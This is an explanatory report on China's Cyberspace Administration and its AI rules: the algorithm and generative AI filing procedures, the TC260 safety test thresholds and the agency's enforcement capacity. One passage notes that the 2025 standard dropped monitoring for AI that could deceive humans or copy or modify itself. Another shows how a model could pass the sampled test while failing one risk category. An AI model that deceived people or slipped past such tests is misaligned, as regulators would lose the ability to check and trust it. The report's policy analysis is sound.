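# China's Administrative Capacity for AI Governance: The Cyberspace Administration and the Algorithm Registry

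## What is the CAC, and what do its AI rules require?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is China's internet regulator. It began as an office for managing online news and propaganda, and now also oversees cybersecurity, personal data and much of the country's artificial intelligence industry. Three sets of rules that took effect between March 2022 and August 2023 require companies to file information with the CAC about many of the algorithms and generative AI services they offer to the public. Filing (*beian*, 备案) means placing the required information on record and receiving a filing number. *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (Zhuang 2026), an article by the agency's director in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, reports that more than 1,300 generative AI services had completed filing by December 2026.

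The effect of such rules depends on state capacity, a state's ability to carry out its decisions. For an AI regulator, this ability has four parts. Information is what the regulator can find out about a system, such as who runs it, what data went into it and how people use it. Expertise is the ability to judge that information, such as telling a sound safety test from a weak one. Coordination means getting ministries, local offices and technical bodies to act on the same decision. Enforcement is the power to make a company comply, through fines, suspensions or removal from app stores. Strength in one part does not guarantee strength in another, so a regulator that can shut down a service overnight may still know little about how it works.

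### From propaganda office to Party institution

*Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), a study by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes the agency's early history. In May 2011 the State Council, China's cabinet, set up a State Internet Information Office inside its own information office, the government name for the Party's External Propaganda Office. The new body was to unify several agencies' work on online news, website violations and government propaganda. In early 2014 the Party formed a leading group on cybersecurity under Xi Jinping and merged the internet office with the group's staff. That August the State Council authorised the reorganised office to manage online content and enforce the rules on it. The office kept its Chinese name but took a new English one, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

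A larger restructuring followed in March 2018. The Party upgraded the leading group to a Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and a State Council notice placed the CAC among the institutions directly under the Party's Central Committee. The notice called the CAC and the Office of the Commission a single institution with two nameplates. It acts for the Party as the Office and for the state as the CAC. The two share a director, an address and a website whose banner alternates between the Party and state emblems.

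This double status gives the agency political weight but blurs its legal accountability. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese digital policy at Leiden University, told Kuo in *In a League of Its Own* that running the Commission's secretariat gives the CAC a direct line to the top leadership and more clout than an ordinary ministry. On accountability, DigiChina found that a court held in 2019 that the Harbin branch was not an administrative organ that people could sue, but in 2020 the Shanghai branch answered a lawsuit, apparently without contesting its status as a defendant. DigiChina found no case against the central body.

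Zhuang Rongwen has led the CAC since August 2018 and still held the post on 1 December 2026. His titles are listed with his Party propaganda post first. He is deputy head of the Party's Central Propaganda Department, director of the Commission's office, and director of the CAC. In September 2026 the State Council appointed Zhang Yongjun as a deputy director of the CAC, replacing Niu Yibing, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026).

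### Powers and local offices

Three national laws widened the CAC's remit beyond content. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 put it in charge of planning and coordinating cybersecurity work across agencies. The Data Security Law of 2021 added the coordination of online data security, and the Personal Information Protection Law of the same year gave it the leading role in protecting personal data. DigiChina nonetheless judged that the CAC had clear power to make rules on its own only for online content and for data leaving the country. According to Creemers, the CAC extended its remit to AI by interpreting its authority over content to include the algorithms that recommend content and the models that generate it. This helps explain why so many duties in the AI rules concern the content a system presents to the public.

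Coordination has been harder in practice than the statutes suggest. Creemers describes years of turf conflict between the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security over data protection, during which few regulations passed; the two laws of 2021 were partly an attempt to settle which agency did what. The CAC does have direct authority over some technical bodies, including the national computer emergency response team and TC260, the committee that writes cybersecurity standards.

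Provincial and municipal cyberspace offices have the same double Party and state arrangement as the central CAC. The central CAC mainly writes rules and decides the most important cases, while the local offices do the great majority of the enforcement. Creemers says that the local offices vary in competence, and that some of the most powerful are in technology hubs such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. How a national rule affects a company may therefore depend a good deal on where the company is based.

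### What the CAC does not publish, and the DiDi case

Chinese ministries normally publish a document setting out their duties, internal structure and staffing, but DigiChina found that the CAC had not done so as of August 2022. It also did not publish its annual budget and accounts, an annual report on open government information or a yearly rulemaking agenda. Its website named the director and four deputies, with short biographies, but gave no organisation chart. This makes the CAC's capacity hard to assess, because outsiders cannot find out how many people review algorithms or what training they have.

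The CAC's action against DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing company, shows how far the agency's power can reach. On 2 July 2021, two days after DiDi raised US$4.4 billion on the New York stock market, the CAC opened its first cybersecurity review. It suspended new user registrations and soon ordered app stores to remove DiDi's apps. The law and practice of the time had not required DiDi to get government approval for the share sale. Eight days into the review, the CAC published a draft amendment that would require certain companies holding data on more than a million people to undergo a cybersecurity review before listing abroad.

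The review of DiDi lasted more than a year, although the normal limit is 45 days, or three and a half months in contested cases. It ended in 2022 with a fine of about 8 billion yuan (US$1.2 billion). An unnamed official listed many unlawful acts by DiDi, but the CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds and never explained why it had opened the review. DigiChina suspected a political motive, because DiDi may have gone ahead with its listing after the regulator asked for a delay. That inference is hard to confirm or refute without the full decision. The CAC published no decision on two other companies that came under review in the same month as DiDi. Those companies issued short statements saying they had corrected unspecified problems.

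### The algorithmic recommendation provisions (1 March 2022)

The CAC issued the first of the AI rules on 31 December 2021, together with the national market regulator and the ministries for public security and for industry and information technology. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translated the full text in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* and noted that the earlier draft had put the CAC alone in charge. In the final version, the CAC keeps "overall coordination" and the other agencies supervise within their own fields.

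The provisions cover anyone in mainland China who uses algorithms to provide information online. Article 2 names five types of algorithm: generation or synthesis, personalised recommendation, ranking and selection, search filtering, and dispatching and decision-making. The last type includes the systems that assign orders to delivery riders and drivers.

Some of the duties serve political control. Providers must promote "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and trending lists (Articles 6 and 11), and they may not use algorithms to manipulate those lists or to influence public opinion (Article 14). Other duties resemble consumer protection rules elsewhere. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendation and delete the tags a platform attaches to them (Article 17). Providers may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They also may not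 charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits, or neglect workers' pay and rest when an algorithm allocates the work. The final text dropped the draft's ban on discriminatory or biased user tags.

Article 24 requires the providers it covers to file within ten working days of starting a service. The filing must include the provider's name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the content the provider intends to make public. The provider must then display its filing number on its website or app.

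For breaches that other laws do not punish, the authorities can issue a warning and order corrections. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service's information updates and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. A company that obtains its filing with false materials loses the filing and faces the same range of fines. The maximum is about US$15,000, and the DiDi fine was 80,000 times larger. That fine was based on the cybersecurity and data laws, which pose the serious financial threat to a large platform.

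### The deep synthesis provisions (10 January 2023)

Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The CAC issued rules on it with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security on 25 November 2022, according to China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022). Deepfakes were the best-known target, but the definition includes question-and-answer dialogue, so the rules, issued the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT, also covered chatbots.

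The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) place duties on companies that offer these services to users, on the "technical supporters" that supply the underlying technology, and on app stores, which must check whether a service has completed its security assessment and filing. Providers must verify users' real identities before letting them publish, and must review both users' inputs and the system's outputs. A service that edits faces or voices must prompt users to get consent from the person whose face or voice is being edited.

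Labelling is the most distinctive duty. Providers must attach a technical mark to all generated or edited content, and add a conspicuous label where the content might mislead the public, as with a simulated conversation, a cloned voice or a swapped face. Nobody may remove these labels. In March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies issued separate labelling measures, *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). These build on the earlier duty, citing the recommendation and deep synthesis provisions as part of their legal basis.

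Article 19 extends the filing requirement to deep synthesis providers and their technical supporters. The provisions set no fines of their own, but Article 22 refers to penalties in other laws. Article 21 lets the authorities require a service with larger security risks to suspend updates or new registrations.

### The generative AI interim measures (15 August 2023)

The third set of rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), applies to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. The CAC issued the rules on 10 July 2023 with six other agencies: the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning; the National Radio and Television Administration; and the ministries of education, of science and technology,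 of industry and information technology, and of public security. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it (Article 20).

These measures go further into how companies build a model. Training data must come from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. Any use of personal information must rest on consent or another legal ground. Companies that use human annotators must write clear annotation rules, train the annotators and check samples of their work. Providers are responsible, as producers, for the content their models generate. That content must uphold "Core Socialist Values", and providers must take steps against discrimination. If they discover illegal output, they must stop it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter. Article 19 matters most for what the regulator can learn, because it requires a provider under inspection to explain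 its training data, annotation rules and algorithms, and to supply technical and data support.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing under the 2022 provisions. Authorities again apply the penalties in other laws first. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can issue warnings, criticise publicly, order corrections and finally suspend the service, but they cannot impose fines.

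The April 2023 draft was considerably stricter. Sun and Zeng compared the two versions in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, and the law-blog post *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) lists further deletions.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Provider must ensure that data are authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities | Sun and Zeng |
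| Illegal output | Provider must prevent a repeat within three months | Provider must stop, remove, correct and report it, with no three-month limit | Sun and Zeng |
| Profiling of users | Prohibited | No prohibition | Sun and Zeng |
| Users' real names | Provider must verify them | No such duty | *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None | Sun and Zeng |

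Deleting the real-name checks matters less than it seems, since most generative services also fall under the deep synthesis provisions, which still require them. The new exemption in Article 2 is more significant because the measures no longer cover companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can train a model of any capability and use it in-house without filing it under these rules.

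Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to comments from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime and from research institutes with government ties. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) interpreted them as an acknowledgement that China had to compete for leadership in AI. Sun and Zeng think the CAC's role shrank, while Bloomberg describes seven agencies with the CAC in the lead. The measures' wording favours Sun and Zeng's view, because it omits the coordinating role that both earlier rules give the CAC. But Article 17 still requires providers to use the filing system that the CAC runs, and control of that system probably matters more than the omission.

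### Who has to file

All three rules require filings for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", roughly the ability to shape what people think or move them to act together. None of the rules defines the phrase. In practice it covers most AI services open to the public, but its limits were unclear from the start. Eleven companies had completed filings by early September 2023, and Sun and Zeng could not tell whether the law had required all of them to file or some had volunteered to reduce their legal risk.

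The texts also leave unclear how demanding filing is. Article 24 allows a provider to file after launch, and Article 25 requires the authorities to grant the filing within 30 working days if the materials are complete, without mentioning any test of quality. But the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang writes in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that companies must pass the security assessment for generative AI before launch, and she calls it a licensing requirement. The procedure that developed for generative AI filing supports her description, and it requires far more than the six items named in Article 24.

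### Amendments and the missing AI law

The three rules remain in place. Zhuang lists them all in the December 2026 article and mentions no amendments, and the generative AI measures are still "interim" after more than three years. The CAC plans to revise an older regulation, the Measures for Internet Information Services of 2000, which the recommendation and deep synthesis provisions cite as a legal basis. Its July 2026 draft has 94 articles and a new section on AI services, according to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026). The section would add AI content labelling to this higher-ranking regulation and forbid companies to force AI services on users. The draft also keeps the public opinion test for security assessments, as CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) reported.

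China has no general AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirmed this in November and reported that the government intends to speed up work on comprehensive legislation. Until such a law passes, the CAC governs AI through these agency rules, which carry small fines or none, and through the underlying cybersecurity and data laws.

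## How does an algorithm or AI model get through filing?

A Chinese company that wants to offer the public in mainland China a chatbot built on its own language model normally goes through two procedures. It submits the algorithm filing online under the 2022 provisions. The generative AI filing goes through the provincial cyberspace office and includes tests of the model itself. Chinese lawyers call this a "dual filing system" (双备案制), according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The article draws on official documents and interviews with several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026*, only an entity based in China can submit an algorithm filing, so a foreign company could not take the same route directly.

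### Algorithm filing

The company logs in to the CAC's filing website and fills in three blocks of information. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes these blocks based on official manuals and templates. The company block covers the business licence, the identity of the legal representative, the identity and proof of employment of the person responsible for the algorithm, a signed commitment letter, and the record or licence that a website needs to operate in mainland China. The product block links the algorithm to the app. The company must also state there where users find each function, how many people use the app each month, whether they can control personalisation and how the app protects minors. The algorithm block covers the name, type and purpose, the data sources, the model's architecture and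 logic, and a security self-assessment report.

The CAC's February 2022 user manual indicates how much detail the online form calls for. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, a newsletter article that goes through the manual field by field, reports a 200-character limit on the algorithm description and drop-down menus for several other answers. The company must state whether the inputs include biometric or identity information. The form also has fields for the open-source datasets or the company's own datasets used to train the algorithm. Pekingnology read these fields as optional, but *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary by Sheehan and Du (2022), treated them as required. If Pekingnology is right, a company could complete this page without naming any training data.

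Nothing in the manual requires companies to submit source code. Sheehan and Du concluded from the manual and further reporting that filing does not give the government direct access to the code. But the manual has no screenshots of the pages on "algorithm strategy" and risk prevention, so part of what companies submit remains unknown.

The self-assessment report is probably the most substantive part of the filing. The CAC supplies a separate template for each of seven categories of algorithm. The categories roughly follow the five types in the 2022 provisions, but they separate search from content filtering, and companies that offer generated content to users from those that supply the technology. All seven templates cover risk mitigation and users' rights. Pi and colleagues compared what else each one requires.

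| Category | Further subjects in the template |
|---|---|
| Personalised recommendation | Content governance, diversity of content |
| Information retrieval | Content governance, diversity of content |
| Ranking and selection | Content governance, diversity of content |
| Content filtering | Content governance |
| Scheduling and decision-making | Evaluation of decisions, model security |
| Generative AI, service provider | Content governance, model security, data security |
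| Generative AI, technical support | Model security, data security |

The Guangzhou company files as a service provider. If it also sells its model to other businesses, it may need to file again as a technical supporter. Baidu has both kinds of filing for its ERNIE model, one for the consumer app and website and one for products for companies.

The company may file up to ten working days after launch. It must report any change to the filed information within ten working days and cancel the filing within twenty working days of closing the service. The review is mainly a procedural check, which Bit Wise's sources described as relatively easy and largely a formality.

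The CAC does not publish most of this information. Its public lists give the algorithm's name, category and purpose, the company, the application and the filing number. The agency releases the lists in batches as Word documents, so anyone who wants to search them has to download and combine the files. The first batch, in August 2022, included short descriptions by the companies. Weibo, a microblogging platform, said its "hot search" feature ranks trending topics by the sum of "search popularity, discussion popularity, and dissemination popularity", multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could essentially have guessed this. The entry for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, is more detailed. It lists the user behaviour that feeds the recommendations and describes a mechanism that mixes in random videos and subjects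 the user rarely watches, but it gives no figures that an outsider could check.

Companies can have a reason to file even when they are unsure whether the law requires it. Pi and colleagues found that Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan (about US$140,000) for each registered algorithm.

### Generative AI filing

A public chatbot also needs the generative AI filing. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether companies start this procedure themselves or wait for the authorities to ask for it. The 2023 measures cover only services for the mainland public, but industry insiders said officials interpreted "public" broadly and might include some products meant only for business customers.

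The Guangzhou company applies through its provincial cyberspace office and submits five main documents:

- a security self-assessment report, covering its data, its model and its safeguards;
- the service agreement with users;
- the annotation rules, which guide the people who label training examples;
- a list of keywords that the service blocks;
- the set of test questions it used to evaluate the model.

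The company also creates test accounts so that officials can try the chatbot before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, possibly several times. No official document explains what the testers ask, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content control was the top priority. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the tests to other institutions, which they could not name.

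How the provincial office and the central CAC divide the work is also unclear. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said they only forwarded documents, and practice may differ by province. The final step is clearer. A guide from the Guangzhou city government, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the provincial office passing applications to the central CAC, which publishes the filing number. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, also lists services that completed filing with the national office. The company must then display the model's name and filing number in the app or on its product page.

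Only part of this procedure has a clear basis in the published rules. Article 17 of the 2023 measures covers the assessment and the algorithm filing, and the CAC's manual sets out the online steps. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline part, in which the company consults local officials, undergoes tests and revises its model. Article 19 includes a duty to support inspections, which might justify the test accounts, but it does not mention delaying a launch until officials are satisfied. The repeated rounds also fit poorly with the 30-working-day limit in the 2022 provisions.

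### The safety test in numbers

The company must test the chatbot itself before officials do, using criteria from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 set these out in a technical document, TC260-003, and later in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated the first as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and the second as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks the national standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but the introduction to the Chinese original lists support for filing among the standard's purposes, and Pi and colleagues call it a de facto benchmark for companies that file.

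The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert state power or promoting terrorism, pornography or false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

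The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums total 1,130 questions, and the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. It then draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people check the model's answers. It draws at least 1,000 again for a software check, which uses keywords or a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories). In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

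Separate tests check which questions the model refuses, using one bank of questions it should refuse and another of questions it should answer. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by blocking every political subject. The training data must meet their own thresholds.

| Test in GB/T 45654 | Minimum sample | Threshold | Failures allowed at the minimum sample |
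|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items per type of data | At least 96% acceptable | 160 items |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |

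The thresholds apply to each sample as a whole, with no minimum score for any single risk. Suppose the bank of 2,000 questions contains only the required 50 on subverting state power. A sample of 1,000 would include 25 of them on average, and a model that answered all 25 badly and everything else well would still pass with 97.5%. It could also pass the refusal test, because only 20 of the 500 questions in that bank need to concern this risk. A sample of 300 would then include about 12 of them, and the model is allowed to answer 15 questions it should refuse. Officials would be unlikely to accept such a chatbot if they noticed the problem, so their own tests probably matter more than the company's score.

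Users should see fewer bad answers than these scores suggest. The 90% rate applies to the model's raw output, and the company must also screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden content.

The basic thresholds barely changed between the two versions, but fewer of them are now binding. TC260-003 required three checks of 1,000 answers, by people, keywords and a classifier, and made the samples and refusal rates binding parts of the assessment. The 2025 standard still requires a 90% pass rate, but it moves the samples, the size of the question banks and the refusal rates to an appendix "for reference". It also drops the request that providers watch for AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

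Under the 2024 document, a company could run the assessment itself or hire an outside body. If it ran the assessment itself, the legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal assessments had to sign the report. The report could conclude that the service only partly met the requirements, as long as the company explained each failure. The officials who read the report therefore decided whether such a service could launch.

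### Registration or licensing?

A registration system requires a company only to tell the regulator what it is doing, while a licensing system requires the regulator's consent first. The text of the 2022 provisions points to registration, since Article 24 allows filing after launch. But Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie researcher who wrote the commentary on the registry with Du, later described something closer to licensing. Bit Wise quotes him as writing that regulators withheld their acceptance of filings until they "felt satisfied with the safety and security of the models". Angela Zhang's paper supports both readings. She calls the security assessment a licensing requirement. In another passage that Bit Wise quotes, she also reports lawyers' observation that many AI firms now only have to register their assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence before launch.

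Distinguishing the two procedures resolves much of the disagreement. The algorithm filing is registration, because a company can complete it after launch and officials mainly check that the documents are in order. The generative AI filing works as licensing, because officials test the model before the public can use it and can delay the launch for as long as they want changes. Pi and colleagues call the whole system pre-market approval and say that any launch without a filing number is illegal. That is too broad for ordinary algorithms, because Article 24 gives companies ten working days after launch to file, and Pi and colleagues themselves find that the online review is procedural.

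App stores reinforce the licensing effect. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT. It told developers that they lacked the permits to operate in China, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023), an analysis by two lawyers at Han Kun. Some stores now ask for a filing number before they list a new app.

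A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannreally fail the filing process, because if it does not pass, it changes its model and tries again. The CAC publishes successful filings but no refusals. Unlike an applicant for an ordinary licence, a company that spends months in this cycle may therefore have no formal decision to challenge in court.

The evidence for licensing in practice comes largely from a few unnamed lawyers in 2024, who also said the process changed from month to month. Zhang's second description may have been accurate for some companies at the time, and it resembles the lighter procedure that now exists for applications built on someone else's model.

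### Applications built on filed models

The Guangzhou company could avoid most of this work by building its chatbot on a model that another company has already filed. If the chatbot app calls that model directly, through a programming interface or otherwise, the company needs only to register the app (*dengji*, 登记) with the local cyberspace office. In September and October 2026, 224 applications completed registration and 133 services completed the full filing. A registered app must display the model's name and either the model's filing number or the app's own registration number.

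This arrangement puts most of the testing on the company that supplies the model, so officials do not have to repeat it for every app. It also gives app developers a strong reason to choose a filed model, which in practice usually means a Chinese one. TC260-003 required anyone building on another company's foundation model to use a filed one. The 2025 standard omits this requirement, but the registration route is still open only to apps that call filed models.

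The CAC's notice covers apps that call a filed model "directly", but it does not address companies that download an open model and retrain it. Such a company probably needs its own filing, because retraining can change how the model answers and make the original tests unreliable.

### Phones, companions and agents

The CAC extended filing to two newer kinds of service in 2026. The 133 services filed in September and October included three that run on mobile phones and one that offers human-like interaction.

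A model that runs on the phone itself is harder to regulate than an ordinary chatbot, whose provider can filter conversations on its own servers. The provider of an on-phone model may have no contact with the phone while it is offline. The 2025 standard therefore requires users to activate the service through an official channel. The phone must contain a safety module that checks generated content against a keyword list and keeps logs that the phone can upload or export. When the phone is online, the provider must update the keywords and security settings.

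The CAC and four other agencies issued separate rules for human-like companions in April 2026, and these took effect on 15 July. According to Roeingh (2026), in *Love, Simulated*, they cover services that simulate a person's character and way of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction. The rules exclude customer service, study aids and work assistants that do not involve such interaction. Providers must carry out a security assessment when they launch a service, when they make major technical changes, and when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers eight areas, including training data and the protection of minors and elderly people.

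Several large platforms chose to close their companion features. Tencent's Yuanbao did so on 30 June and Alibaba's Qianwen on 15 July, while ByteDance's Doubao gave its users three months to move their data to a sister app. The one companion service in the CAC's November notice is listed among the services filed under the 2023 measures. The agency so far seems to have added companion services to the existing procedure, although it does not explain in the notice how the new assessment relates to the older one. If the Guangzhou company added a virtual partner to its chatbot, it would have to meet both sets of rules.

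It is less certain how filing applies to AI agents, which plan tasks and carry them out with software tools. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, lists three regulatory developments in July 2026, covering agents, ethics and human-like AI. The CAC's November notice mentions no separate filing for agents. An agent that generates content for the mainland public can still fall under the 2023 measures, and would then need filing on the same grounds as a chatbot.

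## How much can the CAC see, check and enforce?

The CAC receives extensive documents from each company that files, but the public sees only a few lines. Pi and colleagues examined the public entries by date, category and company, and read the rules, manuals and templates behind them. The lists that the CAC had published up to November 2025 hold 5,822 unique entries from 3,787 companies and other entities. The count shows who has filed what, but not whether the filings are accurate. Pi and colleagues write that they could not easily observe how officials verify the submissions, or whether those officials have the capacity to do so.

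### What the public registry reveals

The registry began in 2022 with recommendation algorithms, but most entries are now for generative AI. Services that offer generated content to users account for 67.3% of entries, and companies that supply the technology to other businesses account for another 20.0%.

Pi and colleagues infer that most of the entities are small because about 76% have only one entry. They may be right, but the number of entries is a poor guide to a company's size or importance. DeepSeek, for example, has two. The five entities with the most entries, Tencent (33), ByteDance (23), Baidu (19), SenseTime (16) and Xiaobing (14), together hold less than 2% of the total.

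DeepSeek's first entry appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before the company launched the model that made it famous. The CAC therefore had the company on record before most of the world had heard of it. The public entry contains only the same basic details as thousands of others, so it does not show that officials foresaw what DeepSeek would build.

The stricter filing also has far fewer entries than the algorithm filing. By 1 November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the stricter filing and 306 applications had completed local registration, according to the law firm newsletter Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. Pi and colleagues use the algorithm filing's categories, and their percentages imply about 3,900 entries for generative AI services alone, so most of these algorithms probably never went through the stricter procedure. Some had no need to, because one product can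 require several algorithm filings and some products serve only businesses. Bit Wise also reported that for many models the process ended with the algorithm filing. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the remaining 3,000 or so should have completed the stricter filing.

Other systems never enter the registry, mainly the in-house and research models that the 2023 measures exempt. Bit Wise cites an estimate by the technology outlet 36kr that China had 305 models in May 2024. Academic research institutions developed 60 of these and may never have meant to put them online. A laboratory's most capable model could be missing from the CAC's files until someone builds a public service on it, although officials may learn of it in other ways.

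Some services that should be on record are not. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) lists ten enforcement cases that the CAC publicised in September, two of them about AI. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions to several large models through their programming interfaces, without the required security assessment. A company in Sichuan offered chat and image generation through a mini-program, a small app that runs inside WeChat, without the assessment or the labels that the law requires. The CAC can evidently find some services that bypass its procedures, but two cases don't show how many it misses.

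### The pace of filing

The CAC's own totals give a rough measure of how fast it processes generative AI filings. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025), citing a CAC publication, reports a total of 64 by December 2023 and 302 a year later. *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) reports 748 at the end of 2025, and the CAC gives 1,245 for 31 October 2026.

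| Period | Services newly filed | Average per month | Total at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 748 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 50 | 1,245 |

The monthly average has risen two and a half times since 2024, but the pace is uneven. The totals imply that 137 services completed filing in the last two months of 2025, nearly twice as many as in the two months before. A jump that large within weeks more likely came from officials clearing a backlog, or from a rush of applications, than from new staff.

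The longer trend is harder to explain. The CAC may have more reviewers and better tools, or companies may have learned what officials want and submit better applications. Officials may also be reviewing applications less closely. Some evidence suggests that the CAC wanted to lighten the work. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting the full procedure to a smaller number of high-risk models. It had loosened its security assessments of data exports that spring, partly because it could not keep up with those applications either. In August, Zhuang, the CAC's director, promised to "optimize" large-model filing and reduce companies' compliance costs.

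Many of the simpler cases have since moved to local registration. The number of applications registered locally rose from 105 at the end of 2024 to 955 by October 2026. This could free officials to spend more time on each new model, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do without knowing how long each review takes, how many rounds of testing it involves, or how often officials send a model back.

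Outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate, because the CAC publishes completed filings but not refusals. 36kr's estimate that only around 45% of the 305 models had completed filing by May 2024 is not a pass rate, since the other 55% include models still under review and models whose developers never applied. If none of the 60 academic models had filed, the share among the rest would have been about 56%. Even a true pass rate would mean little, because companies can revise a model and try again. The share of models that pass on the first attempt would be more useful.

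### Expertise and workload

The best-known evidence on the CAC's expertise is a report, cited by Sheehan and Du, of one meeting at which ByteDance staff resorted to metaphors and simple language to explain themselves to CAC officials. Sheehan and Du concluded that the agency might lack the in-house expertise to understand what companies file. The meeting took place before the end of 2022, and the officials present may not have been the people who review filings, so it is weak evidence about the agency as a whole and even weaker evidence about the agency in 2026.

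Sheehan and Du also thought the registry could help build the missing expertise, because even a basic record would show officials where their knowledge was limited and what to ask for next. The rules have developed in roughly this way. The CAC now has separate self-assessment templates for different types of algorithm, and Pi and colleagues think these reflect a sophisticated understanding of the technology. But writing good questions doesn't mean the CAC can judge the answers, and Pi and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the authorities can verify such detailed submissions.

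The CAC's technical bodies may fill part of the gap, as may the unnamed institutions that, according to some of Bit Wise's sources, test models for the CAC. Outsourcing can add skilled testers quickly, but the quality of the review then depends on organisations that the public cannot identify.

Outsiders can estimate the CAC's workload more easily than the size of its workforce. In September and October 2026, 133 services completed filing, or about three per working day, and many of them probably went through several rounds of testing. An outsider would need staffing and budget figures to judge whether that is a heavy load, and DigiChina could not find those figures in 2022.

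Provincial offices share the work, and some appear to ask technical questions. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a CAC statement on its campaign against AI misuse, reports that Zhejiang's office examined training data and models' ability to screen content. The office also organised frequent regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that a change to the model has not caused new faults. Guangdong's office combined technical patrols and manual review with site visits and formal summonses. This is the CAC's account of its own branches and includes no test results, but it fits Creemers's view that the strongest local offices are in technology hubs.

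### App stores

App stores carry out part of the enforcement. Since the removal of ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023, several stores have regularly checked whether apps have completed their filing. Huawei added a special review of filing and labelling during the first phase of the 2026 campaign. The CAC told Xinhua that by September, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had tightened their vetting and were rechecking apps already in their stores (*China cracks down on AI misuse*, 2026).

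Apple added a compliance page for mainland China in November, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). It covers apps with features such as chatbots, image and video generation, and voice or face editing. Developers must provide the compliance information when they submit a new app, and those with existing apps have until 31 January 2027. Developers that use another company's technology may also have to supply the authorisation or usage agreement.

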